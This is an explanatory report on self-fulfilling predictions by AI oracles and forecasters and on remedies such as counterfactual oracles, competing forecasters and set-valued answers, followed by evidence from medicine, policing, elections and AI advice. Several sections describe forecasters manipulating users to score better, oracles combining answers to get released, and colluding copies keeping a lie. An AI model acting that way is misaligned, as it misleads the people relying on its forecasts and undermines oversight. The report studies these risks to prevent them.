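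Suppose the oracle must name the share that will rise most this week. Without its prediction, ten shares would rise by 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. If being named adds half a percentage point to a share's rise, the oracle can be right only by naming the best share. If being named adds four points, the oracle will be right if it names any of the top four, so its choice partly determines which share rises most.

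The reward also has to cover only one answer at a time. Otherwise the oracle could gain from a series of answers that are harmless separately but harmful together. For questions with no obvious way to check the answer, such as which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then basing the oracle's reward on how much better its choice turns out than the random one.

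### When several oracles run at once

A list of safe answers protects people less if they combine the answers of several oracles. Suppose designers trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half would be on the safe list, but nobody would have checked all 1,024 combinations. One of those combinations might get both oracles released. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this arrangement safe only if people can verify and score the first half before asking for the second.

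Counterfactual oracles can also interfere with one another. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen after people read the second oracle's answer.

A commenter on Dai's essay pointed out that the same thing can happen by accident if several groups build counterfactual oracles for the same market. Each oracle learns only when its own answer is hidden, but the other oracles' answers are usually visible at those times.

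The earlier video platform example shows how large the effect can be. Visitors watch a certain video for 10 minutes if they see no prediction, and each minute in a prediction they see adds half a minute to their viewing time. Suppose two departments each run a counterfactual oracle and hide its predictions one time in ten, independently of each other. When the first oracle's prediction is hidden, the second's is still visible nine times in ten. If the second oracle predicts x minutes, the average viewing time that the first learns from is 10 + 0.45x minutes. If both keep learning, their predictions settle at about 18.2 minutes. A single counterfactual oracle's prediction would settle at 10 minutes, and ordinary retraining would lead to a prediction of 20.

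Most of the feedback has returned, even though neither oracle learns from cases in which people saw its answer. The departments could prevent this by using the same random draw, so that both predictions are withheld together, but rival companies would find that harder to arrange.

### An answer about a different world

Heitzig objects to asking an AI what would happen if nobody read its answer. The person asking intends to read the answer, so they know the premise is false. If the outcome depends on what people believe, the answer describes a different world from the one in which it is read.

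Heitzig's example of the founder and her startup includes a detailed, invented rule for how people react to a forecast. With no forecast, the startup has a 40% chance of success. If the founder and her investors read that figure, they lose some confidence and the chance falls to 31%. The counterfactual oracle's answer of 40% is correct only if nobody sees it.

The objection matters less when people want to know what would happen if they did nothing. In the school-closure example, a health authority needs to know that the risk of an outbreak is 80% with the schools open. The figure remains useful even though the authority responds by closing the schools and the risk falls to 20%. The objection is more serious for the founder, because she wants to know her chances after everyone has read the answer.

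*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a check that could warn her. The oracle makes two predictions, one assuming that nobody will see it and one without that assumption. On the video platform, these would be 10 minutes and 20 minutes. Users can infer from a wide gap that publishing a forecast could change the outcome a lot. For the startup, however, the second prediction could be 10%, 80% or 90%, since each would come true if announced. The size of the gap would therefore depend on which one the oracle found.

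### Leaving the oracle out of its own model

An oracle that didn't know about itself might seem unable to exploit its influence. Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor would probably lack this self-knowledge by default. It might know that some machine makes forecasts, but it would treat that machine like any other object in the world. It wouldn't know its answer until it had finished working it out, so it couldn't take the answer's effects into account while doing so.

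One commenter on the essay argued that training favours simple models, so it would tend to merge a predictor's machinery for making forecasts with its machinery for modelling the forecaster. The predictor would then recognize itself. Maxwell replied that training data seldom contain anything about the model being trained, and that people don't understand neuroscience just because they have brains. Another commenter thought the answer depended on the data. If a predictor's forecasts affect the outcomes later used to score it, this commenter argued, training will favour a version that finds self-consistent forecasts.

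Even if Maxwell is right about training, a predictor with no model of itself can still produce self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose the founder's oracle has no such model but is given the news. It first gives the startup a 40% chance. The next day's news includes a report that a respected forecast put the chance at 40%, so the oracle predicts how investors will respond and lowers its answer to 31%. Its next answers are 23% and 17%, and they keep falling towards 10%, where the forecast matches the startup's chance after investors have responded to it.

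Bengio and colleagues designed their predictor to keep no memory between questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan over several answers. This wouldn't stop the slide towards 10%, because the newspapers preserve information from one question to the next.

A second forecaster can cause the same problem within a single answer. Suppose an oracle has information that a rival's forecasts always come true, and it builds its own forecast by revising a description of the future until it is consistent. If the rival's forecast is wrong in that description, the oracle changes it, which changes what people do and may require another revision. The revisions can stop once the rival's forecast is self-fulfilling, and the oracle may then report the outcome the rival forecast. Removing the oracle's information about itself doesn't prevent this, and it makes the oracle less accurate wherever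 its own answers affect what happens.

### Forecasting each response separately

The health authority could avoid a self-defeating forecast by asking for two forecasts, 80% if the schools stay open and 20% if they close. Whatever the authority then decides, the forecast for that decision is correct. Climate scientists similarly predict temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

Boeken and colleagues state exactly when this works. Let Y be the outcome, A the response that people choose and F the forecast. Conditioning on the response removes the forecast's effect if

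P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Once the response is known, changing the forecast doesn't change the chance of the outcome. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and nothing else affects both the response and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse: if designers know which things affect which, but nothing more about those effects, this separation must hold for them to be sure that a correct forecast exists.

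The requirement about other causes matters when, for example, officials also have confidential hospital data. If they close the schools after a reassuring forecast, the data probably look bad, whereas a closure after an alarming forecast is much weaker evidence of bad data. The chance of an outbreak given a closure then depends on the forecast again, even though the forecast affects only the officials' decision.

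A bank run fails the test more directly. An oracle could forecast the chance of a run if the bank borrows cash and the chance if it doesn't, but depositors would read those forecasts too. Adding the depositors' behaviour to the list of responses would solve the problem but make the answer useless, since everyone knows there will be a run if most depositors withdraw their money.

Hudson gives an example of a list of options that isn't detailed enough. A diner asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without specifying the dish. The forecaster could cause the diner to order something cheap by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal. More detailed options reduce this influence.

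Even with a complete list, the forecasts still affect which response people choose. In the earlier example of a manager and two projects, the expert gained by talking down the project whose result was harder to predict. Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and they offer two solutions.

The first solution rewards the expert for the manager's success as well as for accuracy. Suppose success is worth 1 to the manager and failure is worth 0. The expert receives that amount plus a fifth of an accuracy score, which is 1 minus the squared error. If the expert is honest, the manager chooses the project with a 50% chance of success, and the expert receives 0.5 + 0.15, or 0.65, on average. If the expert steers the manager to the project with a 25% chance, the expert averages only about 0.41. Under the accuracy score alone, the expert would have done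 better by steering, averaging about 0.81 instead of 0.75.

This works if the gap in value between any two options is larger than the weight on accuracy. But it also rewards the forecaster for what happens in the world, so training again encourages it to choose predictions by their consequences. Hudson points out that users would have to write down what they value, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes their values or their ability to report them.

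The other solution penalizes the forecaster for error but not for uncertainty, because the uncertainty part of the squared-error penalty created the incentive to steer. Without that part, all three honest forecasts in the bank example have a penalty of zero, so the forecaster no longer gains by exaggerating or by preferring one correct forecast to another. Boeken and colleagues show that two outcomes for each response are enough for an unbiased estimate of the error part. But the outcomes must come from the same situation under the same forecast, which is a serious obstacle for one-off events such as the failure of a particular bank.

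### Making forecasters compete

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor that maximizes its accuracy score announces exactly 70%, just too low to trigger the care, and 90% of these patients die. Asking for conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without, doesn't help by itself. The predictor scores best by reporting a 90% risk without extra care and an even higher risk with it, so the hospital again withholds the care.

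Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and acting on the most favourable forecast. Each forecaster's reward is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the hospital towards an outcome that is easier to predict, the others can predict it more easily too, and the gain cancels out.

In the manager example, an expert no longer benefits from lying. Suppose one expert claims that the first project has only a 20% chance while the other reports honestly. The manager acts on the more favourable forecast and picks the first project. Under the logarithmic score, the dishonest expert averages −0.92 and the honest one −0.69, so the liar loses 0.22 and the rival gains as much. If both experts claim 20%, the manager picks the second project and both get zero, but either could then gain 0.22 by switching to the truth.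 An expert who exaggerates the second project's chance to 90% gets the manager to choose it, but loses about 1.19 to an honest rival.

Hudson proves that every equilibrium leads the user to the action they would choose if they knew the truth. An equilibrium is a set of reports where no forecaster can score better by changing only its own. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can guarantee that result. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The method also works for long lists of actions, because a user can find the best of a million in about 20 comparisons by repeatedly splitting the list in half.

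To test the theory, Hudson built a toy world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. He deliberately let the training signal pass through each forecast's effect on the user's choice, so that models could learn to manipulate the user. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the action the user chose, because they steered the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results levelled off early. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose, and the user's results kept improving.

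In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network removed the manipulation faster and more thoroughly than blocking the reward for influence. Competition against an exact copy worked only about as well as blocking the reward. Hudson suggests that a small disagreement helps because the more accurate forecast then gains when the user chooses the action the two forecasts disagree about.

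The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments are far simpler than any real decision. Collusion is a larger worry. Two copies of a model that tell the same lie each score zero, the same as if both had told the truth. A forecaster aiming only to maximize its score would switch to an honest forecast to improve it, but copies that shared some hidden goal could keep lying with no loss in score.

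Competition also depends on the forecasts being conditional. Suppose instead that an editor asks two forecasters for the overall chance of a bank run and prints the higher figure. Printing a forecast of p makes the chance 0.06 + 0.9p, so the correct forecast is 60%, because printing it makes the chance 60%. If one forecaster says 60% and the other says 100%, the editor prints 100% and the chance becomes 96%. The forecaster who exaggerated wins, with an error of 4 points against the honest forecaster's 36.

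A prediction market reduces this problem by giving each forecaster only a small part of the influence. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a simple market whose published forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by how much money each trader has. Under the quadratic score, a trader with 1% of the money does best by giving a forecast within about half a percentage point of the event's true probability, even if that probability shifts by one point for every one-point change in the published forecast. A trader with a large share of the money can still gain by moving the published forecast.

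### Blocking the training signal

Developers can keep the question and the scoring rule unchanged but block any training signal that passes through the forecast's effect on the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson showed that, for yes-or-no events, this kind of training can settle only on a correct forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues extended the result to forecasts over many outcomes.

Treutlein and Hudson describe the process as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part picks the best forecast given the oracle's beliefs about the world, and the other updates those beliefs to account for the forecast. The game is in equilibrium when neither part can do better by changing its own choice. This happens only when the forecast and the beliefs agree, so the equilibria are exactly the fixed points.

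The oracle's starting point can still affect which fixed point it reaches, as in the bank example. The founder's oracle would end at 10% if it started at 75%, and at 90% if it started at 85%, and a random number generator might have chosen the starting value. Nobody has an incentive to steer the founder, but she would probably want a better reason than a random starting value for getting one prediction instead of the other.

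The forecast may never settle. Treutlein and Hudson prove, under some technical conditions, that a forecaster's average error shrinks to zero if its average score catches up with that of an expert who always knows the true probability. This can happen even while the forecast keeps moving between fixed points. For example, the oracle could give the founder a forecast of 10% in one year and 90% in another, and both could be accurate.

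### Answering with a set

Heitzig proposes removing the oracle's choice of number by having it report a set of probabilities, selected by a rule fixed in advance. The simplest rule would require only that the probability that results from announcing the set falls inside it. But the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both pass, so the oracle would still have to choose. The whole range from 0% to 100% also passes, but it gives the founder no information.

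Heitzig's rule is stricter. It allows for readers who narrow the set down and act on only part of it. For every part they might adopt, including no forecast at all, the resulting chance of success must be in the set. The set must also contain nothing else. In symbols,

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where C is the announced set, C′ is any part of it, and f(C′) is what happens if people act on that part.

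Several sets can meet this condition, and the oracle reports the smallest, which Heitzig calls the least fixed point. A theorem of Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski shows that it always exists, because enlarging a set can only add to the reactions its parts could cause. If forecasts have no effect, the smallest set contains a single number, the ordinary forecast.

The oracle can build the set starting with an empty one. With no forecast, the startup has a 40% chance, so the oracle adds 40%. Announcing 40% makes the chance 31%, so it adds 31% too. Announcing 31% alone gives 23%, and announcing both numbers gives 27%. The oracle keeps adding results in this way, including any values that the results approach without reaching. The finished set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%.

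The forecasts of 80% and 90% never appear, although each would come true if announced. The tipping point between decline and success is 80%, so reactions that start from 40% lead down to 10%. Heitzig therefore offers an even-handed version that starts with 40% and all three self-consistent forecasts in the set, and gives the full range from 10% to 90%.

A scattered set is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers allowing only unbroken ranges. In this example, the smallest such range runs from 10%, the chance with no forecast, to 40%, the forecast that repeated questioning would eventually reach.

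These rules leave the oracle nothing to choose, but the designers still have to choose between the rules, and their choice affects the startup's chance of success. By Heitzig's formula for how the founder reacts, announcing 10% to 40% gives her startup about a 22% chance of success, while announcing 10% to 90% gives it about 41%. Both answers are self-consistent, and Heitzig leaves open which rule is better. At least people would choose the rule in public and before anyone asked about a particular startup, so an oracle couldn't adjust it to suit the case.

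The wider range is also much less useful to someone deciding whether to leave a job. Even a narrow range depends on good estimates of how people would react to ranges the oracle never announces. Heitzig lists this as another open problem, because an outcome can only test the one answer people received. The same lack of evidence affects the altered world models and the Scientist AI's estimates of what its own answers would cause.

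### The remedies compared

In the table, "choice" means the selection of one answer when several would come true if announced.

| Remedy | Does it remove the influence? | Does it remove the incentive? | Does it remove the choice? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | No | Yes, if the scoring is secure and no other oracle interferes | Yes | Describes a world in which nobody read the answer |
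| Low-bandwidth oracle | No, but it limits the possible messages | No | No, but it shortens the list | Can't give detailed answers |
| Oracle that ignores itself | No | Only partly | No | Less accurate where its answers matter |
| Conditional forecasts | Only within each forecast, since people still use them to choose a response | Not under ordinary scoring | Yes, if the response carries all the influence | Needs a complete list of responses |
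| Conditional forecasts with joint scoring | Same as above | Yes, unless the forecasters collude | Yes, on the same condition | Needs several well-informed forecasters |
| Blocked training signal | No | Yes, unless developers later select for low loss | No, the starting point and method decide | May settle on a harmful forecast |
| Set-valued answer | No | Yes, if training rewards only accurate estimates of reactions | Yes for the oracle, but designers must choose the rule | The range may be too wide to help |

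## How far do real forecasts and AI advice move people?

Under most of the proposed remedies, forecasts can still influence people, so the danger depends partly on how strongly people react to real forecasts. The reaction can be strongest where people base a decision on a single number alone, as sometimes happens in hospitals.

### Forecasts that decide a treatment

A model that predicts patients' outcomes can harm those patients and still look accurate afterwards. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) explains most clearly how this happens.

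In one hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. People with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival and the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, and the patients who lost it were the only ones it was helping.

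Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital has 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Radiotherapy makes no difference for patients with slow-growing tumours, but it raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for those with fast-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
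| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is a common measure of how well a model tells patients apart. It is the chance that the model predicted better survival for a randomly chosen patient who lived than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. A useless model scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Here 20 more people die and the AUC goes up, because the patients with the worse forecast now do even worse.

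A calibration check, which compares predicted with actual survival, would show that something had changed. The model predicts 40% survival for people with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive. In the later journal version, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) note that researchers assess calibration much less often than they assess measures like the AUC.

Good calibration isn't reassuring either. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, using it didn't change patients' outcomes. Either the hospital treated the same people as before, or it changed treatment only for people whom the treatment doesn't affect. A model that improves decisions should therefore become less well calibrated.

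These results come from theory and simulation, with no patient data. The proofs cover two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In the simulations, harmful models appeared without unusually strong treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. This makes the problem plausible but doesn't show how many real models have it. Doctors do sometimes use forecasts this way. For example, they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to help avoid heavy treatment of patients with a poor outlook, because they expect it would be futile.

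The best way to find out whether a model helps is to give it to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then compare their patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer such a trial to comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction, since other things in a hospital change too. They also note that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus on predictive performance, which improved in the radiotherapy example.

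### Mistakes that nobody can discover

A poor prognosis for someone in a coma can have an even larger effect. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old whose heart stops. Doctors restart it, but he doesn't wake up, and tests suggest severe brain damage. His family and his doctor agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but because he died, nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

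Hidden mistakes of this kind make a test look more accurate than it is. Suppose doctors give 100 coma patients a poor prognosis, and 10 of them would recover if treatment continued. If the doctors withdraw life support from 80, unable to tell which ones would recover, only about 2 patients will recover, and the prognosis will seem to have been right about 98% of the time instead of 90%. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* acknowledges that this bias is difficult to eliminate, although its researchers tried to account for it.

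There is also some evidence against self-fulfilling prognoses. Some patients stay on life support despite a poor prognosis, so doctors can see whether they recover. In *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*, doctors followed such patients long after they had left hospital and found no unexpected late recoveries. They concluded that their own prognoses were unlikely to be self-fulfilling. They had made these prognoses cautiously, combining several kinds of test and usually waiting at least seven days.

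The strength of this evidence depends on the number of patients and on why their treatment continued. If each patient had a 10% chance of recovering, a group of 20 would still show no recoveries about 12% of the time. These patients also weren't a random sample, so they may have differed from those whose treatment stopped.

A fixed rule can also go out of date without anyone noticing. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. People with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant might fall below that cutoff. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of them, the hospital's records wouldn't show it, because none of them would be getting the treatment.

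### Warnings that prevent what they foretold

The same kind of risk score can help people if the response to it is good. Hospitals use models to estimate how likely a patient is to return soon after discharge. As *When Predictions Shape Reality* explains, a high score may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient well, which makes the forecast wrong. A bank may instead respond to a borrower's high risk score by charging more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

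A model can look bad because its warnings worked. Suppose that, without treatment, 40% of the patients it labels high-risk and 20% of those it labels low-risk would have a heart attack. If a hospital that had treated nobody starts giving the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk, both groups will have a 20% risk. With equal numbers in each group, the model's AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would stop using it, even though acting on its warnings had prevented 20 heart attacks for every 100 high-risk patients.

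People who give warnings face a similar problem. If a teacher tells a student that she will fail, and the student then studies hard and passes, other students may take the next warning less seriously. A politician who pays for flood defences has to justify the cost to voters who never see the flood that the defences prevented. Both can partly avoid this by making the forecast conditional. The teacher, for example, can say that the student will fail unless she studies more.

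An accurate warning also achieves little if nobody can do much about it. Wisconsin's public schools have a system that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo and colleagues found that it ranked pupils' risk accurately, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect on graduation. They argued that officials could direct help about as well by looking at pupils' schools and districts instead of individual scores. The system's influence was limited by what the schools could offer.

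### Small effects on many people

The best-known experiment on self-fulfilling forecasts took place in an American elementary school in the 1960s. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils would make remarkable intellectual gains over the next eight months, but they had chosen those pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the chosen pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than the other pupils' (King and Mertens, 2023, *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*).

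Because the children were chosen at random, the forecasts contained no information about them, and any difference had to come from what the teachers expected. The size of the effect is less certain, and King and Mertens cite later reviewers who caution against overstating it. Rosenthal and Jacobson gave out only good forecasts, to avoid harming anyone, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of bad ones.

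Since 2011, many American cities have used software that predicts where crime will be high. More officers then patrol those places and record more offences there, so the forecast can appear correct in police records. King and Mertens point out that the forecast needn't have affected the actual level of crime.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but one has 11 recorded offences and the other has 10. Every night the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol records one more there. After 100 nights, the first district has 111 recorded offences and the second still has 10. If residents of each district also reported one offence a night, the totals would be 211 and 110, which is less lopsided but still wrong.

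*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, shows mathematically that this kind of loop can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates are. Reports from the public weaken the loop without removing it, but developers can correct for it by giving less weight to offences found in places that police were already likely to visit. The paper analyses a model of policing, so it doesn't measure how much the loop has shifted patrols in any particular city.

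Elections are harder to study, because every voter sees many forecasts at once. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes ran experiments instead, published in 2020 as *Projecting Confidence*. People who saw a candidate's probability of winning were more certain of the result than people who saw the expected share of the vote. In a game where voting cost money, lopsided probabilities also made players less likely to vote. This result may not apply to real elections, because the game's stakes were small and people also vote out of habit or duty.

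Even a real effect of this kind would seldom decide an election. Suppose that 10 million people intend to vote, split almost evenly, and that a confident forecast keeps one in 500 of the leading candidate's supporters at home. The candidate loses about 10,000 votes, which changes the result only if the lead was smaller than that.

### Following an AI's advice

Advice influences behaviour more directly than a forecast does, because it tells people what to do. A 2025 British trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, suggests that people often follow AI advice. Participants discussed their health, careers or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and most later reported following its advice. In the long run, however, they were no happier than people who had only chatted casually with an AI.

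The trial relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and some of them had probably been inclined to do those things already. Advice to sleep more or talk to a manager is also easy to accept, so we can't infer from the result how many people would follow a strange or risky plan.

In a trial that measured the finances of small businesses in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave some entrepreneurs an AI adviser they could message on WhatsApp and gave others an ordinary business guide. They report in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* that the AI adviser had no effect on average, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well did better with it and those who had been struggling did worse. Gains and losses can offset each other in an average, so the lack of an average effect is poor evidence that the advice had no influence.

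One possible reason for the difference is that the struggling entrepreneurs asked for help with harder problems. If so, this is a bad sign for plan-writing oracles, because people would most want plans for problems they couldn't solve themselves, and they often couldn't check the answers.

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic looked for more serious effects. They searched people's conversations with the company's own model, Claude, for exchanges that might distort what users believed, valued or did. Severe cases were rare, though more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. The researchers could mostly see only the conversations, so they usually judged the potential for harm rather than what happened to users afterwards.

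Researchers also found that users tended to rate the more worrying conversations favourably. A company that trained a model on such ratings could unintentionally reward it for this kind of influence. Even a rare problem can affect many people. If it occurred in one conversation in 10,000, there would be 10,000 cases in 100 million conversations.

### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

The best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people at answering ordinary questions about world events. They are usually compared with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with unusually good forecasting records.

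In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports scores from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. A forecaster who was always certain and always right would score 100, and one who gave every event a 50% chance would score 50. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each of a list of events that all then happened. Harford concludes that both people and computers are much closer to guessing than to perfection.

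One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems are answering different ones today. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, makes this objection in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that its adjustment for the difference grows less reliable over time. In July it described the evidence as more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead, and the institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

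A contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by comparing people and AI systems directly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals (0 would be a tie) |
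|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In this contest, the best individual forecasters were still human, and professionals took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so it also matters which bots people listen to. In another contest, the Metaculus Cup, a bot was in first place on 20 August, and AI systems held five of the top ten places at about that time. That count comes from *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that build these systems.

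AI forecasters seem to be weaker on conditional questions, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. This weakness matters for safety because one of the main ways to avoid self-fulfilling predictions is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response.

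Such forecasts are hard to test because only one of the possible paths happens. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilizations, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. How well the results apply to real policies is uncertain.

Forecasters also struggle to predict AI progress. Last summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2026, but AI solved one within months.

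### Does anyone trust them enough to move events?

There is no good evidence yet that a public AI forecaster has enough followers to change the large events it predicts. Alexander's reaction to two forecasts is a small example of why. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which his movement is working towards, and got answers of 1% and 2.2%. He was dismayed, but decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at and carried on. If he and his allies had believed the forecasts and given up, the treaty would have become even less likely.

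He is also pessimistic about politicians and the public, who already ignore plenty of good advice from experts and from AI. But he thinks people may accept a precise figure such as 11% more readily from a machine than from a person. A well-known AI product could also build a reputation that thousands of separate human forecasters can't.

Price may matter as much as reputation. Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether a new project would help halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A second AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks.

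When forecasts are this easy to get, every possible donor to a project can ask for one, and they may all get nearly the same answer. If a low forecast put most of them off, the project could fail for lack of money, like the startup whose investors read the founder's forecast. Nobody has shown this happening, but it could happen without any one forecaster being famous.

AI forecasts will probably have their early effects in financial markets, because a trader can act on a forecast without persuading anyone. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. He didn't think it could repeat this, because it had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were competing with it. Bets like these move the odds towards the AI's forecast. They don't usually change the event, though people who read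 the odds may react to them.

A forecaster whom investors trusted would have more power over prices, but the effect might not last. When a closely watched investor like Warren Buffett buys a company's shares, other people buy them too and the price goes up. Their buying doesn't improve the company's business, so the price will fall again if profits later disappoint.

A trusted forecaster could make its own prediction fail. Suppose an industry has ten projects, which return 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, or 5.5% on average. The forecaster announces that returns will be poor, and investors withdraw half the money. If the remaining investors can tell which projects are best, they will keep the top five, which return 8% on average. Share prices may fall at first, as forecast, but the average return on the remaining projects rises. Traders who saw this repeatedly would learn to expect it, so the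 effect should shrink over time. The effect is also hard to test, because many other things affect returns.

Forecasts can be very influential without this kind of trust. King and Mertens note that people may rely on a prediction for reasons that have little to do with how good it is. They may have to defer to whoever made it, it may be the only one available, or an organisation may have designed its procedures around it. A hospital can apply a model's survival threshold to patients who don't trust the model or have never heard of it.

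A large effect on one decision could become a large effect on many people if the same rule were widely adopted. If 100 hospitals with 200 patients each adopted the rule in the radiotherapy example, 2,000 more people would die within six months, and the model's AUC would rise at every hospital. The medical studies examine strong influence over individual patients, and the trials of AI advice examine modest influence over ordinary choices. None of them measures what happens when one AI system strongly influences millions of decisions at once.
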